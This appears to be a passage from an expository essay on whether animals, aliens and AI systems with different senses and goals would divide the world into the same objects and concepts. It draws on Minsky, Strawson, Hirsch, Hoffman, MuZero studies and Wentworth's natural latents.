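Minsky tries to fill this gap with sparseness, the claim that some ideas are so much simpler than any rival with the same use that every evolving mind will come across them. His evidence comes from Turing machines, which are abstract computers that follow a finite table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand, beginning with the smallest sets of rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one.

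Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once everything is consistent again, only the names of the numbers have changed. If 139 and 145 become the same number instead, 6 must equal zero and 4 plus 5 must equal 3, which makes the system useless for keeping track of real things. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is enormously more complicated. He applies the same reasoning to worries like Quine's that two speakers could mean different things without anyone being able to tell. One of the two meanings will probably be much simpler, and both speakers will have learned that one.

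Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak". He works through sparseness only for arithmetic, and suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are similar. He also accepts that sparseness must fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. The idea of a mug is complicated in this sense because it involves hot liquids, handles and a contrast with cups and glasses. Many slightly different groupings would serve a coffee drinker about as well.

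### Rescher: science depends on the scientist

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1980s that even an alien science that described nature correctly might share little with ours. He reasoned that a science depends on both nature and the investigators who interact with it. Investigators with different senses, needs and surroundings would study different phenomena and sort them under different concepts, and they might also state their results differently. He still held that human science describes reality, but in human terms.

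One of his examples, jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, challenges Minsky directly. These creatures would have few solid things to count or measure. They might compare quantities without using numbers, and their geometry might deal with flexible structures instead of fixed shapes and sizes. Minsky could answer that they would still discover counting, because it is so simple, and would need it to budget their time and energy. He may be right, but a creature could count its own pulses without dividing the sea into countable things. The jellyfish could therefore have the same arithmetic as us and still not recognize the objects we do.

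*Earth Philosophy* suggests that aliens might take a volume of gas or a force field as their standard example of something physical, but that they would face the same philosophical problems as people, including whether there is an external world. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that aliens might understand time and causality differently. Causes are one of the three things that Minsky expects every intelligence to represent.

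The view that Rescher opposed, which he named "one world, one science", had a well-known advocate in the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, so human and alien science must overlap, and the overlap gives the two sides something to talk about. The philosopher André Kukla thought the argument fails even if aliens have concepts like ours. The blog post *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016) sets out his reasoning. No civilisation knows all the scientific truths, so two civilisations might know entirely different ones. Let X be the hypothesis that their sciences do not overlap, and OS the hypothesis that they do. Since both can't be true,

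p(X) + p(OS) ≤ 1.

Kukla holds that nobody has grounds for calling X likely or unlikely. But anyone who gives OS a probability of 0.8 must give X at most 0.2, and so call it unlikely. He concludes that nobody is entitled to be confident of an overlap.

The inequality also works in the other direction, so a good reason to expect an overlap is also a reason to think X unlikely. The blogger offers such a reason, arguing that human physics already covers everything from the very small to the very large, so aliens must study something on a scale that people have studied. If their science makes accurate predictions, it must have captured some of the structure at that scale. The blogger adds that objects move in much the same way on any planet, which gives people and aliens common ground before either has any science. This is a sensible reply about moving bodies, but it supports agreement on how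 things fall more than agreement on how to divide things into kinds.

Defenders of the argument also say that a civilisation which sends radio messages must know some physics. Kukla answers that organisms could evolve the ability to send and receive radio signals without knowing anything.

Kukla also objects that two parties do not need common ground to communicate. Babies learn a language from adults with whom they have never discussed anything. But as the blogger notes, babies share their parents' biology and surroundings, and possibly an inborn capacity for language.

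### One meadow or many?

In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) used animals to make a case that different minds can arrive at different objects. He asked readers to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, filled with what that creature alone perceives. Inside a bubble, some features of the meadow disappear, and others lose their old connections and form new ones. He called this world the animal's Umwelt, which consists of everything the animal perceives and does.

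His best-known example is a female tick, which has no eyes and cannot hear. Light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig, where she waits. The skin glands of all mammals give off butyric acid, and when she smells it she drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. In experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid of the right temperature. After this one meal she lays her eggs and dies.

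The tick doesn't need to represent a mammal to carry out this sequence. She responds to a smell, then to warmth, then to bare skin, without needing to register that all three belong to one animal. She would do the same if she smelled a dog and landed on a passing deer. Ticks may therefore thrive without tracking any objects at all.

The tick example doesn't refute Minsky's argument, because he limits it to minds that can solve new and difficult problems quickly. He says flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people took only hundreds of person-years to discover it. The tick's method also evolved, and it solves only one problem. But many machines also have only one problem to solve. A floor-cleaning robot that turns whenever something presses its bumper is rather like the tick, and its success is no evidence that it has a concept of a table leg.

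In a later translation of the same monograph, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, von Uexküll denies that all living beings share a single space and time. He argues that even one person lives in several spaces, which partly contradict each other. For example, when somebody lifts a cup to drink, the cup grows in visual space but stays the same size in tactile space. He adds that the drinker doesn't notice the growth. This suggests that people reconcile their senses into a single cup of constant size, as one would expect if both senses were responding to the same thing.

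Gibson's view resembles von Uexküll's in tying perception to what an animal can do. He held that people looking at an object normally attend to its affordances, not its colour, texture or shape. Since affordances depend on the body, animals with different bodies will attend to different things. He defined an animal's niche as a set of affordances. But Gibson rejected the idea that each species lives in a private world. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a horse, and both are facts about the same surface. The environment existed before any animals did, and may contain niches that no animal has yet occupied.

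If Gibson is right, minds with different bodies notice different things, but it is still possible to translate between them. A person who knows how much a water bug weighs can work out where it can stand without having its experiences. Gibson's claim that infants notice an object's affordances first is harder to defend, because infants in Spelke's experiments expected hidden objects to persist months before they would reach for them.

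### Could there be objects without space?

The tick, the water bug and the horse all encounter things in physical space. To explore whether a mind could do without space, the philosopher Peter Strawson imagined a being who experiences only sounds, in chapter 2 of *Individuals* (1959). The sounds have pitch, loudness and timbre but come from no direction or distance. Strawson asked whether this being, whom his student Gareth Evans later called Hero, could have the idea of a thing that goes on existing when he doesn't perceive it.

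Strawson's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. A thing that exists independently of Hero can continue to exist while he does not hear it.
2. Hero has a use for this idea only if he can sometimes judge that a sound is the very one he heard before, and not another just like it.
3. To make that judgement, he needs to be able to think of the sound as having been somewhere in the meantime.
4. People use space for this purpose, so Hero needs space or something that does the same work.

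Strawson tried to supply a substitute for space. Hero always hears a "master-sound", a tone whose pitch varies. Santarcangelo and Terrone (2015), in *Sounds and Other Denizens of Time*, quote Strawson's comparison with a radio, on which other sounds come and go as the listener turns the tuning knob. Pete Mandik, in *Objectivity Without Space*, illustrates the idea with two pieces of music. As the pitch of the master-sound rises, "Ode to Joy" fades and a piece by Bach grows louder. When the pitch falls again, "Ode to Joy" returns. Hero can suppose that it was playing all along at the lower pitch and that he had moved away from it. If he later hears the same tune at a third pitch, he can count it as a different performance. So Strawson thought that Hero would need at least an analogue of space.

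Evans replied in "Things Without the Mind" (1980). According to *Existence Unperceived* in the London Review of Books, he objected that Strawson uses only the differences between the pitches and not their order, so the master-sound lacks the dimension that space has. Evans suggested an improvement in which Hero finds that he always hears sound B after A and before C, and can then draw a one-dimensional map. Hero can conclude that he has moved if the sounds he hears change but their order stays the same, and that two sounds have moved if they swap places in the order.

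Evans thought that even with a map, Hero cannot distinguish a sound that lasts through a gap in his hearing from one that stops and is replaced by an identical one. Hero also cannot say what an unheard sound consists of. Evans held that colours and sounds, as we perceive them, are dispositions to produce experiences in a suitable perceiver. When nobody is perceiving, something else must be present to explain why the disposition remains. For people, this is matter, which has size, shape and mass and fills space. Evans argued that nobody can construct the concept of matter out of sensations, because it belongs to a primitive theory of the world. Without such a theory, Hero has no proper idea of a thing that exists unperceived.

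Strawson answered that a sensory world need not work as ours does. In a purely visual world, a patch of red could simply be red, whether or not anyone saw it, with no matter behind it. Santarcangelo and Terrone defend a similar answer for sound, using an amendment that Strawson made in *Individuals*. They give each inhabitant and each thing its own master-sound, which other inhabitants can hear only when their own master-sounds are close to it in pitch. A master-sound then serves as a body and its pitch as a place. They conclude that a world of lasting things requires a structure in which things can exist unperceived, but that this structure doesn't have to be space.

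Mandik rejects more of the argument. He points out that a flash of lightning can exist unperceived although nobody can perceive it twice, which counts against the second step. This matters less for objects that persist, since people can perceive those again. His objection to the third step is more damaging. Hero could reidentify a tune by whether it comes with the sound of a crying baby, a washing machine or a saxophone, and these sounds have no order, so they form no space. Mandik also observes that Evans never shows why whatever explains an unheard sound must be spatial. *Restricted Auditory Aspatialism* questions the thought experiment's starting point, that purely auditory experience lacks spatial features.

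Software agents make the question less fanciful. Rodney, an early Unix agent, could leave a directory, return and find a file again. Such an agent can use a directory path to keep track of where the file is in the meantime, much as Hero uses pitch to keep track of where a tune is, and it needs no idea of the disk on which the file is stored. Evans's worry still applies, because somebody could have deleted the file and put an exact copy in its place while the agent was elsewhere. Unix gives each file an identifying number but can reuse that number after a deletion, so even a matching number doesn't guarantee that the file is the same one. To know whether it is, the agent has to understand something about how files are created and deleted. The part of Evans's argument that seems most secure is that a mind needs some theory of what keeps things in existence in order to track them when it can't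 perceive them, though the theory need not be about matter in space.

### Mugs, incars and the mug-plus-Moon

A mind that has the idea of a lasting thing still has to settle which things there are. Philosophers have long debated whether people's preference for ordinary objects over strange ones reflects the world or only people themselves.

Eli Hirsch gave the standard example of a strange object in *The Concept of Identity* (1982). He imagined a language without a word for cars. Its speakers talk instead about "incars", which exist only inside garages, and "outcars", which exist only outside them. When we say that a car drives out of a garage, they say that an incar shrinks and vanishes at the door while an outcar grows there. They describe every event correctly and can predict whatever we can. In later work, Hirsch argued that many disputes about which objects exist are merely verbal. In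 his view, each side uses "there is" in its own sense and speaks truly in its own language, and nothing in the world makes one sense the right one.

Theodore Sider disagrees. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), he describes a universe full of fluid, half red and half blue. Its inhabitants ignore the boundary between the colours and divide the fluid along a slanting line, with a word for the fluid on each side. They use both words correctly, so they believe nothing false, but Sider thinks they have the wrong concepts because they miss the world's structure. He holds that "there is" can also match or miss that structure, so the question of what exists has a best answer.

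That answer may not favour mugs, however. In earlier work, Sider argued that if some collections of things make up a whole and others do not, there must be a gradual series of cases between them. For example, a handle could be moved away from a cup a hair's breadth at a time, and it is hard to believe that the whole ceases to exist at one exact distance. But if there were borderline cases, it would be indeterminate how many things exist. Sider rejected this because we can state how many things there are using only logical words such as "not" and "identical", which he holds are not vague. He concluded that any collection of things makes up a further thing, even a mug and the Moon. He later thought that things never make up a further thing, and that there are only particles in various arrangements. The world contains both mugs and a mug-plus-Moon on the first view, and neither on the second.

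In *Objects: Nothing Out of the Ordinary* (2015), Daniel Korman defends the common-sense view that there are mugs and tables but no incars. Critics call this arbitrary, because people accept islands, which seem to be islands only while they stick out of the water. Korman replies that an island still exists when the sea covers it but is no longer an island, whereas an incar is supposed to cease to exist when the car leaves the garage. He also considers the objection that evolution and culture would have led people to believe in mugs whether or not there were any. He answers that people may be able to grasp directly which arrangements of matter make up an object. If that is right, people's beliefs about objects are better justified than the critics claim, but it gives no reason to expect the same ability in a machine.

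What is worth tracking may matter more than what exists for predicting how a machine will see the world. A mug's handle and base move together, so a learner that knows where one is can predict where the other is. The mug's position doesn't help it predict the Moon's, so a learner with limited memory has no reason to track the mug-plus-Moon, even if such an object exists. This is Minsky's economic argument again, and it gives a reason to treat mugs as objects that doesn't depend on having human hands.

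Incars are a harder case, because their parts do move together. Whether cars seem simpler than incars depends on the language we start with. In ours, defining an incar takes a special rule about garage doors, but a speaker of Hirsch's language could say that cars are the complicated things, since a car is an incar in some places and an outcar in others. Nelson Goodman made the same point about strange colour words in the 1950s. We might instead compare what a learner has to sense. A learner has to check where the garage door is to sort cars into incars and outcars, but not to follow a car. Yet this depends on the learner's senses. A security system whose only cameras are inside a garage picks up each vehicle at the entrance and loses it at the exit, so it tracks something very close to an incar.

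### What argument alone cannot settle

Minsky and Rescher could agree about everything so far and still disagree about how many good ways there are to divide up a given environment. If one way of grouping things takes far fewer resources and predicts much better than all the others, as Minsky suspects, learners with quite different bodies should find it. If many ways are about equally good, small differences in senses or interests will lead learners to different groupings, as Rescher expects. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a recent proposal in AI research, is in line with Minsky's view on this point. Neither Minsky's premises nor Rescher's determine the number of good groupings, and it may well be different for moving bodies than for crockery.

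We can still use argument to choose informative experiments. Based on the examples of the garage cameras and the tick, we could vary a learner's senses while keeping its surroundings the same, or vary how many different problems it has to solve. To test Rescher's appeal to interests, we could also compare learners that have the same senses and surroundings but different goals.

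## Do a system's goals change the categories it forms?

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. The frog eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. When it needs somewhere to lay its eggs, it can treat fresh and very salty pools alike, because the eggs would fail in both. When it is hungry, it has to tell them apart. Its senses are the same both times, and only its goal differs.

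Goals determine which differences are worth detecting, among those a system's body can detect. Two robots with identical bodies may therefore form different categories, and how much those categories differ should depend on how many goals each robot has and how varied those goals are.

### The interface theory of perception

The psychologist Donald Hoffman takes the most radical view of how goals shape perception, arguing that natural selection favors perceptions for their effect on fitness (roughly, survival and reproduction), not for their accuracy. Hoffman and Singh (2012) add that fitness depends on the organism, its state and the type of action as well as on the world. Hoffman's interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop, where two files can appear in the same folder although the computer stores them in different places on the disk. The folder is useful because it hides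 such details. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman called space, time, physical objects and causality "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight". If he is right, even the principles that Spelke found in infants, such as solidity, belong to the human interface, and a machine with other goals might have no reason to share them.

Categories that ignore the real order of things can be the best ones, as a small example shows. Suppose an animal must choose between two pools, each holding from 0 to 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. Too little water leaves the animal thirsty and too much may drown it, so the score peaks at 50. A pool with q units is worth q points up to 50, and 100 − q points above that. The animal perceives each pool only as one of two labels. If the labels differ, it picks the pool whose label has the higher average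 score, and if they match, it picks at random.

The obvious labels are "low" for pools under 50 and "high" for the rest. But low pools pay 25 points on average and so do high ones, so the labels are no help and the animal earns 25. Suppose instead that it labels pools between 25 and 75 "middling" and all others "extreme". Middling pools pay 37.5 on average and extreme ones 12.5. At least one of the two pools is middling three times out of four, so the animal earns

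¾ × 37.5 + ¼ × 12.5 = 31.25.

An animal that perceived the exact amounts would earn 33.3, and no other pair of labels earns more than 31.25. But the label "extreme" covers both nearly empty and nearly overflowing pools.

### What "fitness beats truth" proves

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, turns Hoffman's idea into a theorem. The paper illustrates it with a similar resource that ranges up to 100, but the theorem compares two ways of using the same labels, not different sets of labels. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably produced each label, then chooses as if that guess were certain. One using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced the label.

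In their numerical example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 points, and the best food is rare. One sensation most probably comes from the 4-point food and another from the 3-point food, so the Truth animal picks the first sensation and earns 5 points on average. But the 20-point food more often causes the second sensation, which is worth 6.6 points on average, and the Fitness-only animal picks that one. The theorem states that, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

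(N − 3) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of labels. This comes to one third for four labels and about 98 per cent for a hundred. For two labels, as in the example of the pools, it guarantees nothing.

The Truth animal loses because it uses accurate information poorly, ignoring what it knows about the less probable states. Prakash and colleagues argue that their result also holds when payoffs change over time, since Fitness-only is still the better strategy at each moment. But to recalculate its averages after a change, the Fitness-only animal needs to know a good deal about the world, namely how probable each state is given each label. Evolution could make this unnecessary by building in a fixed value for each label, but only if the payoffs stay the same.

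### Adding a second goal

Suppose the animal with the pools sometimes has to store water for a dry season, and for this goal more water is always better. We keep the stakes equal by making a pool with q units worth q/2 points for storage. The animal knows which goal it is pursuing but has to use the same labels for both.

| Labels | Drinking | Storing | Average if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
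| Low (under 50) and high | 25 | 31.25 | 28.1 |
| Middling (25 to 75) and extreme | 31.25 | 25 | 28.1 |
| Scarce (under 33.3) and ample | 27.8 | 30.6 | 29.2 |

When the animal only drinks, the best band for "middling" runs from 25 to 75. When a third of its choices are about storage, the best band runs from 30 to about 83. When half of them are, it runs from 33.3 to 100, so the fullest pools no longer share a label with the emptiest. The labels now follow the order of quantity, with a single boundary between less and more at 33.3, though 66.7 does equally well. If storage becomes more common still, the best boundary moves towards 50.

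The storage goal makes this convergence rather easy because a payoff that always rises with quantity favours labels that follow quantity. Berke and colleagues tested the same idea in simulations of evolving populations, but excluded all such payoffs. They used 11 quantities of a resource, and each agent had a fixed rule that labelled every quantity red or green. In each of 100 rounds, an agent saw only the colours of between 2 and 11 of the quantities, learned which payoff applied, and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their labels with occasional random changes. The researchers tested nine different numbers of payoffs, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number.

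With a single payoff, the most common labels at the end followed the real order in only 8 per cent of simulations, much as Hoffman's theory predicts. The figure rose to 12 per cent with 5 payoffs, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. It rose even though only about 1 in 100 of the possible labellings follow the order, so both the starting population and the random changes favoured the others.

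A system may not need two thousand goals, because the researchers drew those payoffs at random and many were nearly the same. In further simulations with only two payoffs, they varied how much the two overlapped. When the payoffs were almost identical, 90 per cent of simulations ended with labels that broke the order. When they overlapped by about half, 91 per cent ended with labels that followed it, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all did. The variety of goals therefore matters more than their number. Adriano Angelucci and colleagues make the related argument in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that, in a changing environment, apparently useless information can increase fitness up to a point.

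Hoffman could reply that perception might switch interfaces whenever the goal changes, so that a stick looks different to someone who wants firewood than to someone who wants a weapon. Berke and colleagues doubt that human vision works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines look unequal even to a person who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals can alter perception, and say their argument depends on perception being inflexible. They also note that a perceiver with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could devote one dimension to each task. Both possibilities may be more plausible for machines, since engineers can feed the current goal into a network along with the image and give the network thousands of internal dimensions.

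### What a machine's model can leave out

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that engineers define to reflect the task. Some of these machines also learn a model of the world and use it to plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such a model only needs to be right about what affects reward.

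Their definition uses two standard ideas. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function gives each state of the world a number, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from there. To evaluate a policy, the machine repeatedly updates the value of each state s:

new value of s = average of (r + γ × value of the next state),

where r is the immediate reward and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always produce the same updates.

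Suppose a robot bumps into a mug, which comes to rest with its handle on the left 70 per cent of the time and on the right 30 per cent. For a sweeping robot, both outcomes might have a value of 4. A model that wrongly treats them as equally likely still predicts the correct average, so the robot could ignore handles altogether. For a robot that collects crockery and can grip only from the right, the value might be 0 when the handle is on the left and 10 when it is on the right. The true average is then 3, but the faulty model predicts 5. This robot needs an accurate model of handles, even if it has the same camera as the sweeping robot.

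Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. In a world with ten states and four actions, describing how actions change the world takes 360 independent numbers. With four suitably different policies, five independent value functions leave at most 200 dimensions in which the model can vary, and ten leave none. A value function that is a weighted sum of the others rules out no further models, so the variety of goals matters more than their number, as in the simulations with overlapping payoffs.

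Engineers still expect general-purpose machines to leave some things out of their models of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that even a model for an agent with many tasks only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

### What MuZero learned

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is the best-known program with a model of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how engineers train the model to predict reward, value and the program's own choice of action, but not what the board or screen will look like. In principle, the model could therefore discard any information that doesn't matter to winning.

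*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 80 MuZero agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the bat-and-ball game Breakout. The study compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions actually brought. Predictions were accurate over short sequences but got worse over longer ones, even for the agents' usual behaviour, so the models were not fully value equivalent. The errors were larger for actions the agents seldom took. What a model captures therefore seems to depend on the agent's habits as well as its goal.

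Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures. The decoded Go boards had their stones in the right places, at least for familiar positions, but the Breakout pictures lacked the ball and the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurred. MuZero's internal states probably still contained some information about where the ball was, because an agent could hardly play Breakout well without it. The decoder may have omitted the ball because it learned to match whole images, and leaving out a few pixels barely increases its error. Guei and colleagues also trained the network partly to make its observations recoverable, so the accurate Go boards don't show what information MuZero would keep without that training.

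That extra training made little difference to how well MuZero played. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise reports that when MuZero also learned to predict observations, its model became slightly more accurate but its behaviour did not change qualitatively. Evidently, systems can play similarly even when their internal states hold different amounts of detail.

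MuZero's states also lack some of the consistency we might expect of an ontology. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that when the program simulates a series of moves, its internal states usually drift away from those it forms from observations of the resulting situations. MuZero can therefore represent the same position differently depending on whether it predicted or observed it.

### Why agents with many goals need a world model

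Each trained copy of MuZero has a single goal, to score well in one game. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can reach many goals, its behaviour must contain enough information to reconstruct a predictive model of its environment.

The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's effects do not change over time. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions and does not act at random. It can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

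In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice of goals and watches what it does. Suppose a mug has a 30 per cent chance of falling over each time a robot nudges it. The robot has to nudge it 20 times, standing it up again after each fall. It succeeds if it turns left at the start and the mug falls at most k times, or if it turns right and the mug falls more than k times. An ideal agent turns right if k is 5 or less and left if k is 6 or more. The switch happens at 6 out of 20, which is 30 per cent. By repeating this for other states and actions, the observer can recover all the probabilities without looking inside the agent.

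If P is a true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. An agent that can handle longer sequences must contain a more accurate model. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered good models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

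This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. But it doesn't rule out his view for simple agents. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its behaviour, even if the agent is optimal. A robot that turns whenever something presses its bumper may be an agent of this sort.

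*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe the whole state. The extension covers even an agent to which every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the real states and an agent must know the relevant probabilities to succeed at them. If the goals refer only to the agent's observations, the result no longer holds. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is a camera image without crumbs might succeed without a model of anything outside the camera's view.

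Neither version of the theorem shows that a capable agent divides the world as people do. Whoever sets the goals has already described the environment in terms of certain states, such as "the mug has fallen over". The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour carries information about how those states change, but the agent's internal states could encode this information in quite different terms. Richens and colleagues note that they proved that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

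### Which differences could survive broad goals?

A system with narrow goals can group things that affect its success in the same way. We should therefore expect two such systems with different goals to share few categories, even if their bodies are identical. As each takes on more varied goals, it has to keep more of the distinctions the other needs, so their categories should become more alike.

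This convergence probably happens sooner for whole objects than for kinds of object. Carrying, washing, stacking and avoiding things all require a robot to know which parts move together. Far fewer goals depend on the difference between a mug and a teacup, and most of those involve serving drinks to people. The simulations and theorems don't establish this, because they don't address how a learner with broad goals divides a scene into objects. The labels in the simulations divide a single scale, and the theorems take the states of the world as given.

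Some differences between systems' categories could remain however broad their goals are. A system cannot directly distinguish things that affect its sensors in the same way, though it may infer the difference from what happens later. Limited memory and experience could also preserve differences. The error bound allows an agent to know nothing about very rare events, so two capable agents might agree about mugs that fall over and differ about mugs that explode in a microwave. An agent could also reach every goal in a stable environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. Richens and colleagues argue that it would need this knowledge only to adapt to changes in the environment.

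A system with broad goals has to predict more things, but those goals don't directly determine which categories it uses to predict them. A speaker of Hirsch's language of incars and outcars could park, repair and sell cars as well as anyone else. Having more goals would not force her to change her categories, unless those categories took more memory or made new tasks harder to learn.

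## When can one system's concepts be translated into another's?

Hirsch's speaker has no word for a car, but we can easily translate her talk of incars and outcars. Quine's argument gives no reason to expect translation to be this easy in general. Two systems could make identical predictions using internal variables that have little to do with each other. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that this seldom happens in practice. He and his colleague David Lorell have also proved that, under certain conditions, it can't happen.

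### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much simpler than the system itself. A mug contains roughly ten million billion billion atoms, but somebody across the kitchen can predict nearly all its effects on her from its position, shape, colour and perhaps temperature. Wentworth holds that such summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. The second part is the prediction that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

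*Natural Abstractions*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of natural abstractions. The description could be right about which summaries are available in the world even if few learners use them. The theorem that follows mostly concerns the description.

### Mediation and redundancy

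In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observables, which are quantities a system can measure or receive as input, such as the brightness of a pixel. Each agent explains the observables using latent variables, or "latents", which are quantities it does not observe. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks a list of numbers came from repeated rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants to know when she can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

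The answer depends on two properties. Call the observables X₁ and X₂. A latent M *mediates* between them if they are independent once we know M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M).

In other words, M accounts for everything that connects the two. The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from seeing the first. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents use latents that mediate.

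A latent R is *redundant* if each observable alone is enough to fix it:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to tell us the bicycle's colour.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Temperature is redundant because measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of it. Temperature also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give us almost no further information about the details of the other.

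### Why a natural latent can always be translated

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. With two observables and no errors, the proof is short.

1. Suppose we know that M has some particular value, m. Because M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. f₁(X₁) depends only on X₁, and f₂(X₂) only on X₂, so these two quantities are independent as well.
3. Suppose that R could still be either red or not red, with a probability p of being red. Since the two quantities are independent, f₁(X₁) would be red while f₂(X₂) was not with probability p(1 − p).
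4. But R is redundant, so the two quantities are always equal and this probability must be zero. Therefore p is 0 or 1.
5. The same goes for every possible value of R, so m leaves only one value open. R is a function of M.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob uses must determine it. She doesn't need to know anything else about how his model works.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other mediator comes with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, it can no longer vary with X₂. So if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which makes it redundant. A latent that isn't redundant might still translate into one particular Bob's model, but this isn't guaranteed.

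Real latents seldom meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem includes a bound on the error. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If M leaves a dependence of ε₁ bits between the observables, and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R, then

H(R | M) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, which side came up more often), and then repeats the process. The bias mediates exactly, so ε₁ is zero. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually agree about it. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. This can be roughly checked. A thousand flips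 are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies between 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6 per cent of the possibilities, and the uncertainty within it is about 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation halves this, because the first batch fixes its own median exactly.

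### Would learners use natural latents?

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to use the smallest variable that still lets it predict one part of the world from another, and that a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track information that many inputs share. Their argument is close to Minsky's economic argument, but it also specifies which groupings a learner with limited resources should find.

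One of their examples helps explain why lasting things might be among those groupings. In some systems, part of the state stays the same over a long period while the rest gets scrambled. That part is then approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. A mug's shape and the chip in its rim will be the same tomorrow, but the swirl in the coffee will be gone within a minute. A system that predicts tomorrow's kitchen from today's therefore needs variables that carry information about the shape and the chip, whatever body it has.

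But it might not need the concept of a mug. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but his could be a raw image from which somebody could calculate the mug's shape with enough effort. The theorem also doesn't settle what counts as one thing. If a red car with a dented door drives out of a garage, Hirsch's speaker has to explain why the outcar is red and dented just as the incar was. Her model must keep the information about the colour and the dent, as ours does, but she can still say that one thing vanished and another appeared.

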